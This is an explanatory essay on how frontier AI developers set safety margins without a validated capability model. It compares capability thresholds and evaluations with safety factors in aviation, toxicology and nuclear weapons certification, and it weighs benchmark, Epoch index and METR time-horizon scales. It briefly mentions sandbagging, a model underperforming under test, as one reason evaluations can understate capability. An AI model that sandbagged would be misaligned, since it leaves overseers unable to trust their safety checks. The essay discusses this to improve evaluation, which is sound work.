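# Safety margins for AI without a validated model of capability

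## How AI developers test for dangerous capabilities and why they want a margin

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its day, usually a large language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developer builds it by passing huge quantities of text and practice problems through a network of adjustable numbers and gradually changing the numbers to improve the output. Unlike an engineer who designs a bridge to carry a specified load, the developer doesn't specify in advance what the model will be able to do in biology or computer security, and has to find out by testing.

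A developer may not learn that a model has a dangerous capability until after work with it has begun. In early August 2026, after testing an unreleased model called Astra for a few days, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on internal work with Astra that did not meet new, stricter security rules, so some work had evidently gone ahead under weaker ones. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model did have this ability.

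Filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model take time to build, so developers want to find out early and start building them while the model is still some way short of being dangerous. Any deliberate distance of this kind, between the expected state of a system and the dangerous one, is a safety margin.

### Frameworks, thresholds and one example

AI companies set out how they will act on test results in frontier safety frameworks, which are policies of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the idea. The frameworks change often. Anthropic's reached version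 3.4 in July 2026, and a month later Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its own.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the independent evaluation group METR, lists them in nine of twelve frameworks. The level of concern is the degree of a dangerous capability at which existing safeguards would no longer be enough. A capability threshold is a developer's or regulator's written description of that level, and a model that reaches it triggers stronger safeguards. The description can be wrong, because the level of concern does not depend on what anyone knows about it.

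Nearly all of these documents discuss the worry that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives someone with a basic relevant technical background enough meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. The baseline is what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, but the model must significantly help them both to create or obtain a weapon and to deploy it, and the weapon must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the corresponding level for people with low to medium resources and requires additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world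 without generative AI.

These three thresholds are similar, but a model could plausibly cross one and not another. A model that helped a biology graduate create a known agent, but was no use in deploying it, would seem to meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. None of the three includes a number. They rely on words like "meaningful" and "significantly", so someone has to judge whether a set of test results fits those words.

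AI developers could set the limit on risk directly, as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, thought this the more principled approach, but still advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds because estimates of the risk from AI are so unreliable. Capability thresholds are a compromise between risk thresholds and limits on the computing power used in training, which are easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger.

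### From a test score to a safety claim

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could enable severe harm. OpenAI describes two kinds. The first is automated and takes few enough resources to run on every new model the framework covers. For the weapon example, it uses material written by experts in the field to check whether the model can supply useful information, and it also checks whether the model can work directly with relevant tools. OpenAI sets a score beforehand, and a higher result suggests that the model may have reached the threshold. The second kind, called a deep dive, takes much more time and resources. Experts try to get dangerous help from the model, or outside groups run laboratory studies. Some developers also run uplift trials, which compare how people perform a task with and without the model's help. An internal advisory group at OpenAI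 then reviews all the evidence and recommends a decision to the company's leadership. The recommendation is a judgment based partly on scores, and OpenAI presents it that way.

All of these tests depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests would score close to zero on a test of weapons knowledge, but that score would not show what it could do for someone who had found a way around the refusals. So OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, on its strongest settings, with the best available scaffolding (software around the model that helps it plan, use tools and work through long tasks). METR lists further methods: fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on the relevant kind of task), access to web search or to a computer that runs code, and more computation for each answer.

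Ideally, a developer uses the results to build a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. Google now requires a safety case before external release once a model reaches one of its critical levels. OpenAI is more guarded, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

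The simplest safety case is the inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its confidence in releasing its models had until then come from their limits. Google applies the same reasoning when it treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk. The argument is attractive because it doesn't rely on a filter holding against a determined attacker, but it depends entirely on the test and on the distance between the test result and the threshold.

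### Four errors

That distance can be misleading in four ways. The test measures a proxy for the danger, the testers may not have drawn out the model's full performance, the model or the techniques around it may improve after the test, and the threshold may be in the wrong place.

Testers cannot avoid the proxy problem in the weapon example, because they cannot ask novices to make a biological weapon and count how many succeed. They instead test something related, mostly knowledge. A novice also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes physical access as a remaining, though not absolute, barrier. It is unclear how much a high score on a knowledge test matters given that barrier. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, reported that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly.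 It could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it did not think the passes showed that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such tests can miss a danger or indicate one that does not exist.

A model can do at least as much as testers get out of it, and possibly more, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Google adds that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a capability than its own testers do. In an October 2024 entry in its policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step before it answers, or taking several answers and keeping the best. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.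 A model may also perform worse under test than it would in real use, which researchers call sandbagging. If elicitation can't overcome this, OpenAI suggests assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do, which is effectively a margin.

A model can also become more capable after it is tested. A post-training enhancement is any improvement made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, tools or better prompting, and people keep finding them long after a model's release. Google says its risk assessments may take later capability improvements into account. Repeating the tests helps while the model stays on the developer's own computers. It helps much less once the developer has published the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that make it up) or a thief has copied them, because nobody can then recall the model. The results of slow tests go out of date even without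 any enhancement, because more powerful models are available by the time laboratory studies of the kind Anthropic supported are finished.

Even a perfect test would give the wrong answer if the developer compared the result with a badly placed threshold. Koessler and colleagues thought it unclear whether companies' capability thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level. In the method they describe, a developer decides how much risk is acceptable, builds a risk model that maps the paths from a capability to actual harm, and then finds the capability at which the estimated risk passes the limit. The risk model relies on the same unreliable estimates that led them to prefer capability thresholds, so they want the result to inform the threshold but not determine it. Developers also revise the wording of their thresholds as their understanding of the threat changes. In May 2026, Anthropic revised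 its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely.

A little notation shows how the errors combine. Suppose that test scores, real abilities and thresholds all sat on one scale. (Whether AI capability has any such scale is a hard question in itself.) Let *s* be the test score and *T* the written threshold. Let *p*, *e* and *l* be the amounts that the proxy, the incomplete elicitation and the later improvements add to the model's true ability beyond its score, and let *t* be the amount by which the level of concern lies below the written threshold. The model stays below the level of concern only if

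*s* + *p* + *e* + *l* < *T* − *t*,

which is the same as

*T* − *s* > *p* + *e* + *l* + *t*.

The left side is the margin, which a developer can choose. The right side is what the margin has to cover. Since *p* and *t* can be negative, one term may happen to offset another. But *e* is never negative and *l* rarely is, so a developer who sets all four to zero will tend to underestimate the margin needed.

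### What a validated capability model would supply

Engineers in older industries can often set numerical safety limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Such a limit is meaningful because, as the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, explains, aviation regulators have empirical data and understand how aircraft fail. The brief says frontier AI has little history to draw on and might fail in ways nobody has seen before.

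Developers lack a validated capability model, meaning a quantitative formula or procedure that predicts from measurements what an AI system will be able to do and has been checked against outcomes. Such a model would give predictions with a known error. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a formula used an AI's scores on quick biology tests to predict what share of novices would complete a harmless laboratory exercise with the AI's help. Suppose also that researchers had tried it on thirty past AI systems and its predictions were within ten percentage points for twenty-nine of them. A developer would then have some idea how much margin to leave, at least for the gap between quick tests and laboratory work, and a critic could check whether the developer had left enough.

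No developer claims to have a validated model of capability. Anthropic, which had once promised a sixfold buffer in computing power, conceded in the 2024 log entry that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it used observation and rough forecasts instead. Its July 2026 policy still doesn't specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Google expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. More effort may not close the gap soon. Nobody wants to observe the outcomes that matter most, so any check has to use harmless stand-ins, which brings back the proxy problem. And a formula that fitted the last generation of AI models might not fit the next.

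Developers keep margins anyway, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI now calls for them. Other things equal, a wider margin is safer than a narrower one, but it triggers expensive safeguards for models that may turn out to be harmless. Calling a margin conservative is a stronger claim, because it means the margin is wide enough to cover the errors one should expect. It is an open question whether anyone can make that claim about a margin in AI while the size of those errors is unknown.

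## What a safety factor means in engineering, toxicology and weapons certification

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a system can bear to the load its designers expect it to bear. People built houses and tools with extra strength long before anyone expressed that margin as a number. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the numerical version to the second half of the nineteenth century and mentions a German railway engineer who recommended a factor of 2 for tension in the 1860s. Aircraft designers, toxicologists and the laboratories that certify American nuclear weapons all use some version of it, but they differ greatly in how much they know about the point of failure.

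### Strength, load and the chance of failure

A steel cable that breaks at 150 kilonewtons (kN), roughly the weight of 15 tonnes, and carries 100 kN has a safety factor of 150 divided by 100, or 1.5. Its margin, in the narrow engineering sense, is 150 minus 100, or 50 kN. The minimum distance between aircraft in air traffic rules is also an additive margin.

Neither number is enough to work out how likely the cable is to break. Cables of the same type differ in strength, and loads differ from day to day. The reliability index takes this variation into account. If *R* is the average strength, *L* the average load, and *a* and *b* their standard deviations (the usual measure of spread), the index is

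β = (*R* − *L*) / √(*a*² + *b*²).

The reliability index, β, is the average margin between strength and load divided by their combined standard deviation. If strength and load vary independently and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of failure is the share of the curve that lies more than β standard deviations below the average.

Suppose both standard deviations are 10 kN. The combined standard deviation is then about 14.1 kN, β is about 3.5, and the chance of failure is about one in 5,000. If both are 25 kN, the combined standard deviation is about 35.4 kN, β falls to 1.4, and the chance of failure is about one in 13. The safety factor is 1.5 in both cases. To reduce the second cable's chance of failure to one in 5,000, its designer would need an average strength of 225 kN, a safety factor of 2.25.

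The same safety factor can therefore be safe in one case and unsafe in another. According to *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a single value of the factor has no engineering significance except to mark the middle of a distribution, and the probability of failure should replace it.

Building codes have moved some way in that direction. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) describes the partial factor method, in which engineers first replace the averages with cautious values, typically a strength that only 5% of parts fall below and a load that only 5% of loads exceed. For the first cable these are about 134 kN and 116 kN, which leaves some room for further factors on each. For the second they are about 109 kN and 141 kN, so the cable fails the check before the engineer applies any factor. European codes allow either partial factors or fuller probabilistic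 methods, according to *Reliability background of the Eurocodes*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

### What factors cover that probabilities do not

Even if the index is more informative than the safety factor, one obstacle to replacing the factor with calculated probabilities is that they depend on extreme values, for which there is little data. Hansson gives the example of the gamma and lognormal curves, two standard models of material strength that experiments often cannot tell apart. This problem is called distribution arbitrariness. Suppose a material has an average strength of 100 kN and a standard deviation of 20 kN. Both curves put the chance of a strength below 90 kN at about 33%. But the gamma curve puts the chance of a strength below 40 kN at about 47 in a million, while the lognormal puts it at about 3 in a million. An engineer could not choose between the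 curves by testing a few hundred pieces.

More data would help with that problem, at least in principle, but not with everything a safety factor is meant to cover. Hansson lists five things that safety factors compensate for in standard accounts of structural mechanics: higher loads than foreseen, worse materials than foreseen, imperfect theory of how a part fails, possibly unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Only the first two are about variation. The other three are possible errors in the theory or its application, and Hansson doubts that a calculation could accurately adjust for the possibility that it is itself wrong. He thinks a good engineer would fit lifeboats even to a ship that a risk analysis found practically unsinkable, where they would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved.

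Decision theorists call a situation one of risk if the probabilities are known and one of uncertainty if they are not. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, listed 24 principles from the safety engineering literature in four groups, one of which is safety reserves, and found that this distinction helps explain important aspects of them. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, concluded that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and evaluating safety measures, but in most applications uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure. Safety factors remain essential for dangers that have no meaningful probability.

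This seems right as an argument for keeping some reserve, but it doesn't determine how much. An unknown failure mechanism could reduce a cable's strength by a third or by nine tenths, and a safety factor of 2 is enough only for the first. The size of the factor has to be based on something else, usually some kind of experience.

### Aircraft structures

Aviation has unusually good experience to draw on. American regulations require an aircraft's structure to withstand its ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the limit load, roughly the greatest load expected in service. Zipay, Modlin and Larsen trace the history of the 1.5 factor in *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*. Designers in the early 1920s used a nominal factor of 2.0. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for tail loads, and made it a formal design requirement in 1934. Engineers chose the figure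 without a theory, having noticed that aircraft with an inferred factor of 1.5 were flying safely, and kept it as they gathered more flight data.

So engineers rely on a convention and a flight record instead of a complete model, and tests support both. Strength and load are measured in the same units, and engineers can apply force to a real wing in a test rig until it reaches the ultimate load or breaks.

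Zipay and colleagues also give a simplified calculation of the effect of changing the factor, assuming that loads follow a normal distribution and that every airframe fails at exactly the ultimate load. If the limit load is three standard deviations from the mean, a factor of 1.5 puts the ultimate load at 4.5, and the chance that a load exceeds it is about 3 in a million. A factor of 1.4 puts it at 4.2 and raises the chance to about 13 in a million, roughly four times as high, while saving only about 4% of structural weight. They caution that many other things affect reliability, but the example shows that a small cut in the factor can greatly increase the chance of failure when only extreme loads cause it.

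Even a safety factor of 1.5 is sometimes too little. The same paper gives a partial list of seven airliners that broke up in flight between 1963 and 1991 after exceeding their limit loads, mostly in storms or severe turbulence. Others survived, including a Boeing 727 that fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds in 1979 and landed with all 89 people on board alive.

Zipay and colleagues define the factor's purpose more narrowly than Hansson does. They say it covers loads above the limit, the bending those loads cause, and parts slightly thinner than the analysis assumed but still within tolerance. In their view it does not cover mistakes in the analysis, variation in materials or manufacturing errors, and it is luck if the spare strength saves an aircraft from one of these. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Aircraft makers can reserve the factor for overloads because they deal with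 the other errors separately, through statistical strength values for each alloy, quality control and structural tests.

Spacecraft engineers have often raised the safety factor of parts they could not test. Skylab's untested launch shroud had a factor of 3.0, for example. Over time, 2.0 became an unofficial rule for untested structures. Zipay and colleagues reject the rule because a high factor cannot make up for a wrong understanding of how load travels through a structure. Similarly, a wide margin may compensate for imprecise tests of an AI model, but probably not for a misunderstanding of what makes the model dangerous.

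### Toxicology and the hundredfold factor

Toxicologists can't ethically find out how much of a chemical people can safely take in by giving them more and more of it, so they test it on animals. The highest dose at which they observe no harm in the animals is called the no-observed-adverse-effect level, and it takes the place of a cable's strength in engineering. Traditionally, they divide this level by 100 to set the limit for people. If the level in rats is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram per day.

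The safety factor of 100 came from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where the pharmacologists Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh published the case for it in 1954. Fitzhugh and two retired colleagues, Bert Vos and Geoffrey Woodard, discussed its origin in the FDA's *Oral History of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (1980). Fitzhugh remembered comparing doses that had been safe in animals with doses that had been toxic in people. Vos remembered that 100 had seemed so extravagant that nobody could be wrong by more than that. Woodard suggested that they "got the figure first" and justified it afterwards, and Fitzhugh agreed that this was probably part of it.

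Woodard also recalled that a colleague had compared lethal doses in animals with some corresponding figure for humans, for about 300 chemicals, and found an average difference of about tenfold. Multiplying by another round 10 for safety gave 100. Because the first 10 was an average, the difference was presumably larger for many of the chemicals, and most of the protection had to come from the second 10.

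Dourson and Stara (1983) summarised the published reasons for the safety factor of 100, which included differences in sensitivity among people, the small number of animals in a test, the difficulty of estimating how much people eat, and the possibility that chemicals in the diet reinforce one another. Later toxicologists described the 100 as two factors of ten multiplied together, one for the difference between animals and people and one for differences among people.

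Toxicologists later added more divisors. Clausen and Cantwell give a formula with five: the two tens, a third for estimating lifelong effects from a shorter study, a fourth for gaps in the data, and a fifth for anything else the experts think relevant. If the study in the rat example had lasted only 90 days and the toxicologist chose 5 as the third divisor, the limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 milligrams. Some toxicologists also replace the no-harm dose with a benchmark dose, which they estimate from a curve fitted to all the results.

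These factors allow for what researchers don't know, so they usually shrink as knowledge improves, but Clausen and Cantwell point out that they can also grow. The default divisor of 10 between rats and people is only a guess at how large the unknown difference in sensitivity is. If researchers found that people were much more sensitive to a substance than rats, the right divisor might be larger than 10.

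The hundredfold factor has an informal origin, but it is applied to an experimental result. Researchers give the substance to animals at several doses and see at which dose harm begins. The factor is a convention for the step from those animals to people, and a regulator who doubts it can at least compare past limits with what later happened to people who stayed within them.

### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

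Designers of American nuclear weapons could once get the best evidence that a weapon worked by detonating one, but the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, reported in 2006 that the weapons laboratories had begun work in 2001 on a common method for certifying the stockpile without explosive tests, called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU).

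In a modern warhead, a first explosion, the primary, has to release enough energy to set off a second, much larger one. Let *V* be the best estimate of the primary's energy at the low end of its normal range, and *T* the best estimate of the minimum that the second stage needs. The margin *M* is *V* − *T*. The uncertainty *U* is how far the true energy might fall below *V* plus how far the true minimum might lie above *T*. The laboratories then calculate the ratio *M*/*U*. If it is greater than 1, even the lowest credible energy exceeds the highest credible requirement.

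Suppose, in arbitrary units, that *V* is 10, *T* is 7 and each of the two uncertainties is 1. Then *M* is 3, *U* is 2, and *M*/*U* is 1.5. This ratio resembles the reliability index, which is also a margin divided by a measure of uncertainty. However, the laboratories add the two uncertainties in full and try to make each one a bound on the possible error.

Congress asked for an outside review, which the National Research Council published as *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). The reviewers called QMU a "sound and valuable framework" and wanted the laboratories to use it more, but they also found a good deal missing. The chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology* notes that the laboratories had no agreed definition of *U*. Some might mean one standard deviation and others two. In the example above, if each uncertainty of 1 was one standard deviation,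 a laboratory that used two would report an *M*/*U* of 0.75 for the same warhead. The laboratories recognised that the bounds were imprecise and wanted the ratio to be well above 1.

Most of the numbers come from computer models in which some of the physics is known to be crude or missing. Four adjustable parameters, which the laboratories call knobs, represent processes that scientists do not understand in detail. Designers set them to match old underground tests and experiments on similar devices. The adjusted model may reproduce past explosions well, but the National Research Council could find no clear way to estimate its error for an explosion that had not happened. Estimating that error takes expert judgment about how similar the new case is to the old ones. The same difficulty limits new designs. The reviewers thought that a new warhead could in principle be certified without tests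 if it was sufficiently "close" to tested designs, and they asked the laboratories to look for ways to measure closeness.

They also warned against treating all uncertainty alike. Suppose that 10% of warheads of some type are defective, at random. Using two warheads raises the chance that at least one works from 90% to 99%. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that scientists have a physical constant wrong, in which case every warhead of that type will fail. Using two does not help. Tests of AI models can have both kinds of error. Repeating a test averages out random variation in the answers, but if the test is a poor proxy for the danger, every repetition will be misleading in the same direction.

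QMU is probably the closest of the three to the situation AI developers face, because in both cases nobody can observe the failure that matters. But the weapons laboratories still have records of real explosions, a theory of most of the physics, and a quantity, energy, that everyone measures in the same way.

### What a factor needs

In all three fields, the safety factor relies on four conditions. When these conditions are applied to AI, the model's abilities replace the load and the level of concern replaces the strength.

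Strength and load must be measured on the same scale before one can be divided by or subtracted from the other. Engineers use units of force for wings, toxicologists use milligrams per kilogram for doses, and weapons certifiers use units of energy for warheads. Division also requires a scale with a true zero, and it is doubtful whether AI capability has one.

A safety factor requires a known point of failure or a bound on it. For example, the toxicologist's no-harm dose is only a dose below which the animals seemed unharmed, and QMU uses the highest credible value of the minimum energy. Even a bound can be hard to defend, because the true value may lie in a long tail beyond it. An AI developer whose threshold is written in words like "significantly" has no exact value and, in most cases, no bound, unless experts are willing to supply one.

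A safety factor works only if the response doesn't jump as the load changes. Toxicologists assume that a smaller dose is never more likely to cause harm than a larger one, and dividing a dose by 100 would be pointless without that assumption. Structural engineers assume that a part responds more or less smoothly as the load grows, and they are sometimes wrong. On the first Space Shuttle flight, the pressure wave from igniting the boosters had a higher frequency than expected. It matched a natural frequency at which the orbiter bends, and engineers later found a buckled strut. Spare strength helps less when the structure amplifies the load. An AI model whose dangerous abilities appeared suddenly with a little more training would pose a similar problem, since it could go from well below the level of concern to above it between two tests.

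Finally, the load must not drift, or someone must track the drift. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) allows its factors to be used only where service environments and limit loads are well defined. Designers who cannot meet this condition can allow for drift. The International Space Station's designers used somewhat more cautious assumptions about the thickness of parts because the station had to stay in orbit for more than 15 years, under loads that nobody could fully anticipate and without the inspections and repairs possible on the ground. Weapons designers can plot *M*/*U* against the age of a warhead's gas supply to decide when to replace the gas. In the Netherlands, Steenbergen (2012) derived new partial factors for checking old concrete slab bridges under traffic, most of which lack the shear reinforcement of later designs.

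In these cases the engineers have a good idea of what is changing and can usually go back to the structure. AI developers are worse off once they no longer control every copy of a model's weights, because post-training enhancements can then use up the margin without anyone measuring the change.

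## Whether AI capability has a unit

A wing designer can divide strength by load because both are forces, measured on a scale where zero means no force. AI developers have several numbers that might serve the same purpose, such as exam-style scores and the amount of computation in a training run. Whether any of them can support a safety factor or a safety margin depends partly on its type of scale and partly on whether it rises with the danger or only with general ability.

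### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

An ordinal scale only puts things in order, so equal steps on it can represent unequal differences. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, topaz is 8, corundum is 9 and diamond is 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point at which water freezes. The same two temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, as length, mass and force do.

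A safety factor needs a ratio scale, while a safety margin needs only an interval scale. If a model scores 40 on an interval scale and the level of concern is 60, the safety factor appears to be 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. Moving the zero so that every score rises by 100 changes the factor to 160 divided by 140, or 1.14, although neither the model nor the danger has changed. The margin is 20 both times. Changing the size of the unit would change the margin and every error in the same proportion, so a margin that covered the errors before would still cover them. An ordinal scale supports neither a factor nor a margin, since a gap of 20 in one place may be larger than a gap of 20 in another.

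An AI developer with a good interval scale for capability could calculate *M*/*U*, the ratio of margin to uncertainty that the American weapons laboratories use, without knowing what zero capability means. The margin and the uncertainty are both differences, so moving the scale's zero changes neither.

### Benchmark percentages

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. MMLU, a well-known example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions on dozens of subjects. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4% on it, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Random guessing gives 25%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

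The number of right answers is a ratio scale for counting answers, but only an ordinal scale for ability. GPT-4.1 gained 3.8 points over GPT-4, while GPT-3 gained 11.5 points over GPT-2. Measured against a ceiling of 93.5%, however, GPT-4 had 7.1 points left to gain and GPT-4.1 had 3.3, so GPT-4.1 removed more than half of the avoidable errors. Both descriptions are fair, and the percentages can't be used to tell which step was the bigger gain in ability.

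Benchmark scores are also informative only for a while. They stay near the bottom while the questions are too hard, then climb, then flatten near the top. AI companies have stopped reporting scores on MMLU, for example. A developer who set a safety margin on such a test would have little warning of capability gains when scores were near the bottom or the top.

One advantage of percentages over the other candidates is that the developer chooses the questions. A test on the steps of making a biological weapon comes closer to measuring a particular danger than MMLU, which tests general knowledge, though it is still subject to the proxy problem.

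### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and its index uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare people who have sat different tests. It assumes that a score depends on the gap between the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the test. If *C* is a model's capability, *D* is a benchmark's difficulty and *a* is a number for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, then

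expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an *a* of 0.1, the formula gives scores of 27% for a model at 130, 50% at 140, 73% at 150, 88% at 160 and 95% at 170. Above 140, equal steps in capability produce smaller and smaller gains in the percentage, which makes raw percentages hard to interpret.

Epoch estimates these values by having a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores it has collected. The models need not all have taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link the models in a chain. The explanatory note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists this tolerance of missing results as an advantage of the method, along with the ability to place models and benchmarks on one scale.

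Under this formula, the index has no true zero, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves *C* − *D*, and therefore every predicted score, unchanged. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving every *a* also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch therefore has to fix the scale by convention, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any useful sense.

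The index is thus an interval scale at best. Even its equal steps depend on the reasonable assumption that scores follow this particular S-shaped curve. Stretching parts of the scale and bending the curve to match would fit the same data equally well, but different gaps would then count as equal.

A margin on this scale can be compared with the measurement error. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year, or a little under 1.2 points a month, since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) appeared in September 2024. In an older table, published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a 90% interval from 151.5 to 158.4, about 7 points wide, which equals nearly six months of progress. By September 2026 the same model's interval had narrowed to between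 151.3 and 155.1, a little over three months of progress, presumably because more test results had come in. Claude Fable 5, which took the lead in June 2026, had an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, about five and a half months of progress.

Suppose a developer wants to act two months, or 2.3 points, before the level of concern. The best estimate for Claude Fable 5 was 162.5, so the level of concern would be 164.8. The top of the model's interval was 165.8, a point higher. *M* is therefore 2.3, *U* is 3.3 and *M*/*U* is 0.7, even if the level of concern is known exactly. The developer could not tell a two-month margin from no margin. A one-year margin, or 14 points, would be much larger than the error but would cause more false alarms.

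Epoch's revisions can change the order of models. Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 in the older table, 154.0 to 152.0, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the newer one, 153.3 to 153.1. How long a given margin lasts can also change. The best score among models without extended reasoning had risen by only 6 points a year, so a margin of 7 points would have lasted 14 months on the old trend but lasts six months on the new one.

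Epoch describes the index as a scale of "general capability", so it tracks danger only to the extent that danger rises with general capability. Because the score is an average, two models could both score 155 even if one was much better at breaking into computers and the other at mathematics. Someone worried about cyberattacks could not tell them apart by their scores.

### METR's time horizon

METR uses a more tangible unit, the time a task takes human professionals. Its researchers estimate this time for a set of tasks, mostly in software. They have a model attempt each task, fit an S-shaped curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is the model's time horizon. A one-hour horizon means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a professional an hour, however long the model itself takes.

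Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The horizon had been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months on the earlier trend.

Of all the candidates, the time horizon in hours looks most like an engineer's unit. Hours have a true zero, so a developer could calculate a safety factor. If the level of concern were a horizon of 48 hours, a model at 12 hours would have a safety factor of 4, which is two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace.

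But the ratio is between human working times and may not carry over to the model's ability. The essay *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* points out that METR's short tasks tend to be easy, such as a web search, while the long ones need far more specialist knowledge and problem-solving. A clean measure would vary only task length. METR's time horizon mixes the ability to sustain long tasks with coding ability and knowledge of machine learning, so a doubling from 10 minutes to 20 may be a different kind of improvement from a doubling from 10 hours to 20.

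The 50% threshold is also a convention, and it may not be the right one for assessing danger. If an attacker can try ten times, a model that succeeds on 7% of independent attempts gives them about an even chance of at least one success. An attacker could therefore succeed at tasks well beyond the published horizon.

The more immediate problem is that METR has been running out of long tasks. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was "at the upper end" of what METR could measure without new tasks. If the level of concern is 48 hours, a result of "at least 16" is compatible with a safety factor of 3 or with no margin at all. Writing new tasks would raise this limit, but someone has to establish how long each one takes a skilled person, and that gets more expensive as the tasks get longer. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant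 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update on public models, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Item response theory has the same weakness. If a model solved every question on every benchmark, the results would show that its capability exceeded the difficulty of every question, but not by how much.

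Time horizon measures general ability at long, independent computer work. It is fairly informative about the risk that a model could run a long cyberattack or automate AI research. It is much less informative about the risk that a model could help a novice with a biological weapon, because there a person does the work and the model only has to give good advice.

### Effective compute

Computation is the easiest candidate to count. It is measured in arithmetic operations, so zero means no training, and it makes sense to say that one training run used four times as many as another. But the count is a poor guide to ability because training methods improve. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, though outsiders had assumed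 far more.

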